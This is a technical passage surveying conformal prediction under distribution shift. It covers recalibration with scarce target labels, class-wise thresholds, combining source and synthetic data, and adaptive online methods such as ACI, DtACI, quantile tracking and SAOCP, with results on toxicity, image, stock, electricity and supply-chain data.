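Toxicity prediction is a better test because coverage had fallen there. In *Assessing the calibration in toxicological in vitro models with conformal prediction*, Morger, Svensson and colleagues (2021) trained models on the Tox21 collection of chemicals to predict 12 biological effects. They kept the models, replaced the calibration data with an average of 254 compounds from a later release, and tested on a third release.

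Morger, Garcia de Lomana and colleagues (2022), in *Studying and mitigating the effects of data drifts on ML model performance*, repeated the experiment on 12 datasets from the public database ChEMBL, splitting the compounds by publication year. They also recalibrated models trained on public data, using compounds tested at the chemical company BASF for liver toxicity in rats and chromosome damage in mice (the micronucleus test).

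The table shows results before and after recalibration, at a nominal coverage of 80%. Each compound is either active or inactive, so a prediction set gives a definite answer only if it contains exactly one label. The figures weight the two classes equally, except for Tox21.

| Data | Coverage | Sets with one label |
|---|---|---|
| Tox21 | 69% → 79% | 72% → 51% |
| ChEMBL, latest calibration set | 56% → 76% | 83% → 74% |
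| BASF, liver toxicity | 47% → 82% | 89% → 38% |
| BASF, micronucleus test | 50% → 74% | 94% → 40% |

Recalibration recovered most of the lost coverage everywhere, but the models gave fewer definite answers. For liver toxicity, those answers were right only 49% of the time, averaged over the two classes, so the model still could not do the task even though the new threshold had improved its coverage. Morger and colleagues suggest that the public and company data defined liver toxicity differently, which would be a conditional shift. The test set also had only 15 active compounds, so the 80% coverage for that class could easily be off by 10 points.

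The alternative is to retrain with the new sample. In the Tox21 study, adding the 254 compounds to the training pool of about 7,600 and fitting new models gave 77% coverage, and 71% of sets still held one label. Retraining looks better on these overall figures, since recalibration gained only two more points of coverage and reduced the share of single-label sets by 20 points. But retraining left large coverage errors for the active compounds, which toxicologists most need to find. Recalibration reduced those errors more, though it often made coverage too high.

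One reason for the overshoot is that active compounds were scarce. Morger and colleagues set a separate threshold for each class, and one of the 12 new calibration sets had only three active compounds. At 80% coverage, a finite threshold requires at least four, so with three the standard rule adds "active" to every prediction set.

### Learning where the old model fails

A single new threshold applies to every target case, even if the model is still reliable on most of them. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, introduced earlier for its test on partly shifted data, uses some of the target labels to find the cases where the old model fails. For a two-class task, the method has four steps.

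1. Split the labeled target cases into two parts.
2. In the first part, record whether the old model's top choice was right. Train a second model, the audit model, to predict this from the input and from signals such as the old model's confidence.
3. Turn the audit model's estimate into new class probabilities. If the old model answers "tumor" and the audit model gives it a 70% chance of being right, "tumor" gets 0.7 and "no tumor" gets 0.3.
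4. Compute scores from these probabilities on the second part of the labels, and set the threshold as usual.

A second version keeps the old model's scores and uses the audit model only to form groups. It splits examples by estimated reliability at each of five cutoffs from 0.5 to 0.9 and calibrates so that coverage holds both above and below each cutoff.

The main test on real data used Camelyon17, the tissue images with or without a tumor. The old model was trained on images from one hospital, and the target data was 90% new images from that hospital and 10% images from another. The researchers called a test image unreliable if the old model was right on at most a third of the image's 50 nearest neighbors in a separate labeled set.

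At a nominal level of 90%, every method had marginal coverage between 89% and 91%. The table shows coverage on the unreliable images, with the average set size over all images in brackets.

| Target labels | Old model, new threshold | Retrained model | Audited probabilities | Audited groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18% (1.03) | 86% (1.39) | 64% (1.07) | 75% (1.12) |
| 500 | 20% (1.04) | 89% (1.25) | 79% (1.05) | 84% (1.09) |
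| 2,000 | 24% (1.04) | 91% (1.13) | 90% (1.03) | 88% (1.06) |

Ordinary recalibration failed on the unreliable images at every sample size. These images make up only a few percent of the target data, so prediction sets can miss the true label for most of them with little effect on marginal coverage. More labels did not help much because they only made the estimate of the same threshold more precise.

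Retraining covered more of the unreliable images than auditing at all three sample sizes, but with 200 labels it returned both answers for more than a third of all images. Auditing kept the prediction sets small. Its advantage was clearer when 40% of the target came from the new hospital. With 500 labels, auditing covered 91% of the unreliable images with an average set size of 1.09, retraining covered 89% with an average of 1.24, and the old model with a new threshold covered 49% with an average of 1.28.

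Part of this success depends on the task having only two classes. If the audit model finds that the old model is right only 17% of the time on some kind of image, the other answer must be right 83% of the time, so the method can reverse the answer. With ten classes, knowing that the top choice is wrong leaves nine candidates. On CIFAR-10 photographs, a tenth of them with severely reduced contrast, audited probabilities raised coverage of the unreliable images from 46% to 89% with 2,000 labels, but the average set grew from 1.9 classes to 3.5.

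The researchers say the main limitation when labels are very scarce is the quality of the audit model. If unreliable images are 2% of the target, a sample of 200 contains about four of them, and splitting the sample leaves even fewer to train the audit model. They also describe a variant that uses a third subset of the labels to choose between auditing and retraining, which requires an even larger sample.

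### A threshold for every class

Coverage for each class requires far more labels than marginal coverage. For 90% coverage, the standard rule needs nine labels per class, or 9,000 for 1,000 classes, and even then it guarantees each class's coverage only on average over calibration samples. Han and colleagues, whose comparison of class thresholds appears earlier, set a stricter target of 95% confidence that every class has at least 90% coverage at the same time.

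The largest of m scores from a class falls short of 90% coverage with probability 0.9ᵐ. With K classes there are K chances of a shortfall, so Han and colleagues divide half of the permitted 5% equally among them. A finite threshold then requires

0.9ᵐ ≤ 0.05/(2K).

| Classes | Labels per class | Labels in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57 | 570 |
| 60 | 74 | 4,440 |
| 345 | 91 | 31,395 |
| 1,000 | 101 | 101,000 |

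The number of labels per class grows slowly, but the total soon becomes too large for most users. These are also the smallest samples that give a finite threshold, and the resulting sets are cautious. With 57 labels, the threshold is the largest score, which covers 98% of the class on average. To keep coverage in every class no more than η above the 90% target, the number of labels per class must grow in proportion to 1/η², so halving the excess takes about four times as many labels.

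The table assumes that the user can choose how many cases of each class to label. In a random sample, the rare classes determine how many cases the user must label. If influenza accounts for 5% of a clinic's patients, collecting 57 influenza cases takes an average of 1,140 patients. Han and colleagues simulated 345 classes in which the most common was ten times as frequent as the rarest. A random sample of 31,395 labels, which would give each class 91 if divided evenly, left 59% of the thresholds infinite on average.

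A small calibration sample from the target population can be worse than a large one from a similar population. In the same study, the target for NTU-60, a dataset of 60 actions, was new people. With the standard rule and 19 target labels per class, the weakest tenth of classes had 76% coverage and the prediction sets averaged 7.0 actions. Using source thresholds instead raised that coverage to 79% and reduced the average set to 4.6 actions. Calibrating on target labels matched the 79% only with about 42 labels per class, or 2,520 in total.

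The rule with the stronger guarantee produced sets 4.4 times as large as the standard rule's at 79 labels per class and 2.3 times as large at 149. Under the standard rule, the weakest tenth had a measured coverage of only 84% even with all the available target labels. Finite test samples pull this figure below 90%, so the 76% measured at 19 labels exaggerates the true shortfall.

### Combining target labels with source labels

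The NTU-60 result suggests using labels from both domains, but simply merging them can leave coverage too low. Suppose the courier firm merges 5,000 labeled deliveries from home with 50 from the earlier example's new city, where errors are 1.5 times as large. The 50 new labels barely move the threshold from its home value of 8.2 minutes, so coverage in the new city stays at about 73%.

Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, limit this damage by computing three thresholds:

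- one from the target labels at the nominal rate, such as 90%,
- one from the target labels at a slightly lower rate, such as 85%,
- one from the merged data at the nominal rate.

For ordinary threshold-based sets, the rule is to use the middle of the three thresholds. Average coverage is then at least 85% however misleading the source data are, and the sets are never larger than those from the target labels alone. In the courier example, if the 50 labels give thresholds of 12.3 and 10.8 minutes and the merged value is 8.2, the firm uses 10.8.

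That choice gives about 85% coverage, while the target labels alone would give about 90%. The method therefore lowers coverage to its permitted minimum when the source is easier than the target, as in most harmful shifts. It is most useful when source and target are similar and a small target sample produces an unstable or needlessly high threshold.

An earlier method by some of the same researchers, from *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Lotan and colleagues, 2025), starts with the source threshold. It keeps that threshold if it lies between two of the target scores and otherwise moves it to the nearer of the two. With 19 target labels, a very large source sample, a nominal rate of 90% and the method's tuning value β set to 0.4, those two scores are the 17th and 19th smallest. In the worst case, average coverage is then between 17/20 and 19/20, or 85% and 95%.

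The additional labeled data can come from a related population or from an image generator. In tests on ImageNet and on tabular data, the method gave more informative prediction sets with as few as 15 real labels. The standard conformal rule can't set a finite threshold at 95% coverage with so few labels. The worst-case limits hold regardless of the quality of the additional data, provided the real labeled examples are representative of later cases.

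*Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) combines the source and target samples by weighting them. It allows both the mix of inputs and the relation between input and answer to change, so the weights depend on the class probabilities in the target domain. Estimating those probabilities takes target labels, which are scarce. The method is therefore most promising when the change has a simple form that a small sample can reveal.

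Source data can also make the size of the sets more stable. Min, Peng and Zou (2026), in *Stable Localized Conformal Prediction via Transduction*, point out that average set size doesn't show how much the size depends on the calibration sample. This dependence is a serious problem for methods that adapt the threshold to each input, because they rely on fewer calibration cases at a time. Their method uses labeled source data and unlabeled target data to reduce the variation, and it gave more stable sets when calibration data were limited.

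Full conformal prediction uses every label for both training and calibration, which helps when the sample is small. It adds the new case to the sample with each candidate answer in turn, refits the model and checks whether the case's score is unusually high. This preserves the coverage guarantee without splitting the sample, but it can require one refit per candidate. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) applies the method to CLIP on 11 image datasets, some with hundreds of classes, where the number of refits is an obstacle.

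### Samples that do not represent later cases

All these guarantees fail if the labeled cases differ from the ones that follow, and the easiest cases to label are often unusual. Researchers adapting a model to a new task with a few examples commonly collect the same number from each class. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* instead keeps the natural class frequencies, because a balanced sample would not be exchangeable with later images.

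If the labeled sample has a different mix of classes from the real population, coverage can end up too high or too low. Suppose a clinic calibrates on equal numbers of colds and influenza cases, and its prediction sets cover 98% of colds and 82% of influenza. Coverage on the sample is 90%, but among real patients, 95% of whom have colds, it is about 97%, so the sets are larger than necessary. If influenza were easier to recognize than colds, the same sample design would make coverage too low. A clinic that knows its class frequencies can correct for this by weighting the sample or by setting a separate threshold for each disease.

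Labeling only doubtful cases biases the recalibration sample. If a laboratory sends a pathologist only the images whose prediction sets are empty or contain several labels, it will soon have many labels for difficult cells and none for easy ones. A threshold fitted to those labels would be too high for incoming images as a whole. The laboratory can avoid this by also labeling a small random sample of the other images and weighting each group by its share of all incoming images.

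Late labels can make a sample unrepresentative even when nobody selects it. At noon, a courier firm has delivery times only for the 11:30 orders that have already arrived. Calibrating on those orders leaves out many of the longest delays and gives a threshold that is too low. The firm can avoid this by including every order placed up to a fixed time and waiting until all of them have arrived. In medicine, that wait can last months, and by then the sample may no longer represent current patients.

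In the ChEMBL results, an outdated sample limited how far recalibration restored coverage. Coverage after recalibration was 73% with the older of two calibration sets and 76% with the newer one. Combining them doubled the sample from about 500 compounds to 1,000 but raised coverage only to 77%, short of the nominal 80%. The remaining gap was therefore probably due to further drift, which more labels from the same years could not correct.

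The newer set restored coverage better for the estrogen receptor, but the older set did better for the serotonin transporter, a protein that many antidepressants act on. For the estrogen receptor, the newer set was also chemically closer to the test compounds. The median similarity of a test compound to its nearest neighbor, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.42 in the newer set and 0.29 in the older one. A user with several labeled batches can check how similar each is to the test data before recalibrating, although the labels may follow a different pattern even when the inputs are similar.

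## Keeping coverage on drifting data streams

In many deployments, outcomes keep arriving. For example, an electricity company learns the actual demand every half hour. Such users can adjust the prediction sets after every outcome, widening them after a miss and narrowing them slightly after a hit, instead of recalibrating once and hoping that the new threshold stays right.

### Adaptive conformal inference

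Most methods for streams build on adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. ACI keeps the usual conformal rule but replaces the fixed miss rate α with a working miss rate, αₜ, that changes at every step t:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the prediction set missed the true answer and 0 if the set contained it, and γ is the step size. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005. With α = 0.10, each hit raises the working rate by 0.0005 and each miss lowers it by 0.0045, so one miss for every nine hits leaves it unchanged.

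Suppose a shift causes 30 misses in 100 steps. The 70 hits add 0.035 to the working rate and the 30 misses subtract 0.135, so it falls from 0.10 to 0. At 0, ACI returns every possible answer. That set can't miss, so the rate starts to rise again. With few calibration scores, ACI starts returning every answer before the rate reaches 0. With 99 scores, it does so as soon as the rate is below 0.01.

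A larger step size reacts faster to a shift but makes the sets fluctuate more when nothing has changed.

### What the long-run guarantee allows

Gibbs and Candès proved that, for any sequence of data, the share of misses over T steps differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

With α₁ = 0.10 and γ = 0.005, this limit is 181/T, which falls below one percentage point only after 18,100 steps, or about 72 years of trading days.

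The bound is much tighter for undercoverage alone. The proof relies on the working rate staying between −γ and 1 + γ. Because the rate never falls below −γ, the number of misses can exceed its expected value by at most (α₁ + γ)/γ, which is 21 here.

| Steps | Limit on the gap in either direction | Limit on undercoverage alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 21 points |
| 1,000 | 18 points | 2.1 points |
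| 10,000 | 1.8 points | 0.2 points |

However, all 21 extra misses can occur in a single bad week, and even more can occur after a calm period. If the working rate rises to 0.50 while forecasts are easy, about 100 extra misses can follow before the sets become infinite.

Larger step sizes give a tighter limit, but a very large one makes the method useless. With γ = 10, a hit raises the working rate by 1 and a miss lowers it by 9. If the rate starts at 1, the prediction set is empty, so it misses and the rate drops to −8. The next nine sets are infinite, so they all hit and bring the rate back to 1, and the cycle repeats. Coverage is exactly 90% over every ten steps, whatever the data and however bad the model. The problem doesn't show up in overall coverage or in local coverage (coverage over a short stretch of the stream), but it does show up in a count of empty and infinite sets.

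### Stock volatility and election returns

Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on the volatility of individual stocks, measured as the squared daily return. They refitted a standard volatility model every day on the previous 1,250 trading days and measured coverage in moving windows of 500 days. With a fixed miss rate, local coverage moved far from 90%, and the intervals failed to cover Fannie Mae's volatility during the 2008 financial crisis. With ACI, local coverage stayed within the range expected if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss (a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points over 500 days). The paper shows four of the 12 stocks tested, chosen because the fixed rate clearly failed on them, but ACI performed well on all 12.

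These results depended on the choice of score. Gibbs and Candès had divided each forecast error by the predicted volatility, which keeps the scores at a similar scale in calm and turbulent markets. With the raw error, ACI's local coverage varied much more. A larger step size partly corrected this, but ACI has less to correct when the score's distribution is stable.

Their second test used votes for Joe Biden in about 3,000 US counties in the 2020 presidential election. They ordered the counties by time zone, from east to west, and randomly within each zone. With a fixed miss rate, coverage over 300 counties dropped sharply when the time zone changed, while ACI kept it at about 90%. The votes are real, but the order only approximates election night, when large urban counties also tend to report late.

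### Running several step sizes together

The best step size depends on how fast the data change, which users rarely know. In a simplified model of a stream, Gibbs and Candès derived a step size of √(2d), where d is the average change per step in the ideal working rate. By this formula, a step size of 0.005 suits a stream in which the ideal rate moves by only 0.01 over 800 steps.

Gibbs and Candès (2022) avoid choosing a single step size in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*. Their method, DtACI, runs eight copies of ACI with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128, each double the one before. It averages their working rates, giving more weight to copies that have done well recently. Every copy keeps a small minimum weight, so one with a large step size can gain weight quickly after a sudden change.

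On four stocks, DtACI kept local coverage near 90% with both the scaled and the raw errors, without any adjustment for the choice of score. The deviations from 90% were distributed almost as they would be if misses were independent, so a better method could have improved local coverage very little. DtACI also kept local coverage close to the target for weekly forecasts of COVID-19 cases in four large urban counties. With a fixed miss rate, local coverage swung widely in some of these counties and was persistently biased in others.

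*Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* had objected that ACI might reach the right average coverage by alternating between sets that are too large and too small. Gibbs and Candès tested DtACI for this by grouping trading days by their working miss rate. Coverage was almost exactly 90% in most groups. If the method were only compensating for past mistakes, coverage would have been too high on days with a low working miss rate and too low on days with a high one.

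DtACI's average coverage can stay slightly off target no matter how long it runs. Gibbs and Candès found this bias too small to matter in their examples. Letting two of the weighting parameters decay toward zero removes the bias but gives old data more influence, so they recommend this only when the pace of change is steady.

### Adjusting the threshold itself

ACI adjusts the miss rate and then looks up the threshold among past scores. If the new scores are larger than any past score, no finite threshold is high enough. In *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) instead adjust the threshold q directly:

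qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(errₜ − α).

They call this quantile tracking. Suppose the courier's threshold is 8.2 minutes and the step size η is 1 minute. A miss raises the threshold to 9.1 minutes, and a hit lowers it to 8.1. When the firm moves to the new city from the earlier example, coverage falls to 73%, so the threshold at first rises by an average of 0.17 minutes per delivery. The rise slows as the threshold nears the 12.3 minutes needed for 90% coverage. The intervals stay finite, and long-run coverage still reaches the target if the scores are bounded.

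The full method has two optional additions:

- Error integration adds a correction based on the running total of excess misses. In the version tested, the correction becomes infinite if the total grows too large, so the guarantee holds even for unbounded scores.
- Scorecasting uses a second model to predict the next threshold from patterns in past scores, such as larger errors at certain hours.

For Amazon's daily stock price from 2006 to 2014, ACI and quantile tracking both had reasonable coverage at their default step sizes, though ACI's coverage swung somewhat more. Larger step sizes kept both very close to 90%, but ACI did so by often returning infinite intervals. At its step size of 0.1, two misses in a row lower the working rate from 0.10 to −0.08, which makes the next nine intervals infinite. Capping the intervals prevents this but voids ACI's guarantee. In further tests, quantile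 tracking had about the same coverage as capped ACI, usually with smaller sets.

Scorecasting worked well for half-hourly electricity demand in New South Wales from 1996 to 1998. The forecasting model was retrained only once a day, and its errors varied predictably with the time of day. The scorecaster learned this pattern and widened the intervals in advance, so they followed demand closely and kept coverage near 90% over windows of 50 half-hours. Angelopoulos and colleagues expect such large gains only when the original forecasts are imperfect.

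They also adjusted four-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California. Over ten weeks in the winter of 2020–21, the original 80% intervals contained the true number of deaths twice, and the adjusted intervals contained it seven times. The scorecaster could predict errors in California because it had data from all 50 states, many of which had a similar winter wave. Ten weeks are too few to measure coverage precisely, but the results show that predicting errors can help when a method that only reacts to them would adjust too late.

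A scorecaster can also do harm. If past scores contain no predictable pattern, its forecasts only add noise, as they sometimes did with the Amazon data.

### Coverage in every window

*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a loss that penalizes both misses and needlessly wide sets. At a nominal rate of 90%, the loss is 0.9 times the shortfall if the threshold is below the actual error, and 0.1 times the excess if it is above. With a threshold of 7 minutes, a delivery prediction that is off by 10 minutes gives a loss of 2.7, and one that is off by 2 minutes gives a loss of 0.5.

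Regret is a method's total loss minus that of the best fixed threshold in hindsight. A method that alternates between empty and infinite sets can have perfect coverage but high regret. Even with low regret over a whole stream, a method can perform badly for a month, so the SAOCP method limits regret in windows of every length.

SAOCP starts a new threshold tracker at every step. Some trackers run much longer than others, and the method gives more weight to those with low recent losses. Each tracker uses SF-OGD, which divides the usual step by the square root of the tracker's accumulated squared updates, so the steps shrink over time. At 90% coverage, a miss moves the threshold about a tenth as far after 10,000 steps as after 100. A single SF-OGD tracker therefore becomes stable but may react slowly to a late shift, while SAOCP's newer trackers can still react quickly.

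Bhatnagar and colleagues tested these methods on 4,227 daily series from the M4 forecasting competition, which span finance, industry, demographics and other fields. The table gives average coverage in percent for two forecasting models. The local gap is the largest distance from 90% coverage in any 20-day window, in percentage points. To calculate width, they scaled each series to run from 0 to 1, took the median interval width for each series, and averaged those medians.

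| Method | Coverage, trees | Local gap | Width | Coverage, Prophet | Local gap | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All past scores, equal weight | 77 | 47 | 0.184 | 60 | 61 | 0.349 |
| Recent scores weighted more | 82 | 42 | 0.183 | 72 | 56 | 0.356 |
| Several step sizes, on the miss rate | 85 | 31 | 0.169 | 77 | 40 | 0.344 |
| Several step sizes, on the threshold | 88 | 24 | 0.169 | 87 | 21 | 0.352 |
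| SF-OGD | 87 | 25 | 0.173 | 86 | 22 | 0.354 |
| SAOCP | 87 | 21 | 0.162 | 87 | 17 | 0.349 |

With Prophet, SAOCP raised coverage by 27 points without increasing the median width. It probably widened the intervals mainly when errors were large, though a few extremely wide intervals might not change the median. Much of the improvement came from adjusting the threshold instead of the miss rate.

The local gaps look large partly because only two misses are expected in a 20-day window. Even if misses were independent and occurred at a rate of exactly 10%, the worst window in a 120-day test would be off by about 13 points on average. The test was also hard because outcomes arrived in 30-day batches, so the methods were updated only three times before the last batch.

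Updating brought little benefit when the forecasts were already accurate. With ARIMA, a classical model that had the smallest errors on these series, the equal-weight method covered 90% of outcomes, while SAOCP covered 88% with intervals about a quarter narrower.

Bhatnagar and colleagues also applied the methods to streams of ImageNet photographs. In some streams the images switched between clean and severely corrupted every 500 steps, and in others they gradually became more corrupted. SAOCP and SF-OGD kept coverage over 100-image windows closer to 90% than the other methods did, especially just after a sudden change. The streams were simulated, and the methods received the true label after every image, which few deployed image classifiers would.

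### Comparisons since 2025

Recent comparisons confirm that updating helps, but their results differ on which methods work. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) simulated an abrupt change in a time series. Split conformal prediction's coverage fell to about 84%, while ACI's stayed near 90% at every step size tested. EnbPI, which bases its intervals on the recent errors of an ensemble of models, also stayed near 90%. But in *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), a benchmark with a 90% target, ACI met the target and EnbPI did not. A method's success on a simulated change is therefore weak evidence that it will keep its coverage on a new stream.

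In the 2026 benchmark, MSCP, a version of split conformal prediction for forecasts several steps ahead, had the best balance of coverage and interval width. A simpler method can therefore be the better choice on some collections of series. The leading methods did not differ significantly on the initial series, and the ranking became clear only after the researchers added more.

*Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* (2026) compares quantile tracking with methods that weight recent data more heavily. The table shows coverage and average width at a nominal rate of 90% on ELEC2, a record of Australian electricity prices and demand, and on a bicycle-rental dataset.

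| Calibration | Forecasting model | ELEC2 coverage | Width | Bike coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores equal | Equal weights | 87.0% | 0.594 | 74.0% | 3,640 |
| Recent scores weighted more | Equal weights | 89.1% | 0.606 | 83.6% | 4,078 |
| Recent scores weighted more | Recent data weighted more | 89.3% | 0.509 | 86.2% | 3,190 |
| Quantile tracking | Recent data weighted more | 89.9% | 0.515 | 77.3% | 2,512 |

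Quantile tracking came closest to the target coverage on ELEC2 but fell 13 percentage points short on the bicycle data, where its intervals were too narrow. Its long-run guarantee did not prevent this shortfall on a finite stream. Giving recent data more weight in the forecasting model raised coverage on the bicycle data and made the intervals 22% narrower. Adjusting the threshold alone cannot reliably do both, so keeping the model up to date matters as much as updating the prediction sets.

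Even in these newer tests, a method can be close to its target coverage overall but miss it over shorter periods. *conformalForecast* (2026), which describes a software package, reports that for New South Wales, each method's overall coverage was close to 90%, but coverage over the latest 100 intervals fluctuated appreciably. The methods' ranking by interval width also changed with how far ahead they forecast.

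New methods also need independent tests. *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) introduced ECI, which accounts for how far each score was from the threshold as well as whether it was a miss. When *Relevance-Aware Thresholding in Online Conformal Prediction for Time Series* (2025) retested it, coverage was only 78% to 83% in two comparisons with a 90% target. A modified version reached 90%, but its intervals were about 30% wider in one comparison and 46% wider in the other.

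### Updating the supply-chain models

ACI regained much of the lost coverage on the three supply-chain tasks that had failed worst in 2020. Lee reports gains of 47.5 points for shipping condition, 60.0 for payment terms and 71.8 for sales group.

To keep coverage, ACI produced very large prediction sets. For sales group, they contained about 340 to 410 of the 459 classes (74% to 89%). For shipping condition, they contained about 30% of the 45 classes, and Lee considers this model the only one of the three still usable after updating. The fixed-threshold RAPS sets described earlier were also large for this task, but much smaller than ACI's.

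The reported gains are smaller than ACI's guarantee suggests. Each of these three tasks had 88,942 test orders, so updating after every order with γ = 0.005 would put overall coverage within about 0.2 points of 90%. Adding the gains to the average coverage reported for fixed thresholds gives only 69%, 74% and 84%. The ACI tests used 10 random seeds instead of 50, so they may have started from different coverage levels. Limits on set size or less frequent updates could also explain the difference.

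Lee also tried retraining the models every quarter. This raised coverage by 19 percentage points for shipping condition and 16 for payment terms, but only from 0% to 2% for sales group. The results are from a single seed, and none was statistically significant after correcting for testing three tasks. Most of the improvement came in the last two months, so retraining was too slow to maintain coverage on the earlier orders.

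### Outcomes that arrive late

A four-week-ahead forecast can't be checked for four weeks. Gibbs and Candès left such delays as an open problem in 2021. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) proves coverage guarantees for late outcomes and proposes a diagnostic that relates the delay to the method's memory. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) extends its guarantee to outcomes that arrive up to D rounds late, but constants that depend on the step size become D times as large. This extension is theoretical, and the paper's experiments use a delay of one round.

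Delayed outcomes can severely affect ACI. Suppose a hospital forecasts admissions every day and learns each outcome 28 days later. When the working miss rate reaches zero, all new intervals are infinite, but the outcomes for 28 earlier intervals are still unknown. Each miss lowers the rate nine times as much as a hit raises it, so if all 28 are misses, the rate needs 28 × 9 = 252 hits to return to zero. This means more than eight months of infinite intervals. A smaller step size does not shorten this period, because it reduces the effects of hits and misses in the same proportion.

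*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves that its method for monitoring coverage remains valid when labels arrive late, provided the delays are independent of the misses. The proof does not cover predictors that change while labels are pending.

Delivery times violate this condition because the longest ones are known last. A courier firm that updates its threshold continuously can reduce the bias by recording a miss as soon as a delivery exceeds the upper end of its interval. If the interval is 25 to 39 minutes, the firm knows within 39 minutes whether it covers the delivery time, even if the parcel arrives an hour later. Processing the results in order of dispatch then removes the bias toward quick deliveries.

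### Outcomes that never arrive

If outcomes are missing at random, the user can skip the updates for them. The method then adapts more slowly but still targets the right coverage. If outcomes outside the prediction set are more or less likely to be recorded than those inside it, the method targets the wrong coverage.

Suppose the courier firm records every successful prediction but only half of the misses, because customers often cancel very late orders. ACI adjusts the intervals until 10% of the recorded deliveries are misses. This happens when about 18 of every 100 orders are misses, because the firm then records 82 successes and 9 misses, and 9 is about 10% of 91. Actual coverage is therefore about 82%, although the firm's records show 90%.

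If the firm instead records every miss but only half of the hits, the true miss rate settles at about 5%, and the intervals are wider than necessary. More data will not correct either error. The firm has to follow up a random sample of the unrecorded deliveries, or estimate how often it records hits and misses and weight the updates accordingly.
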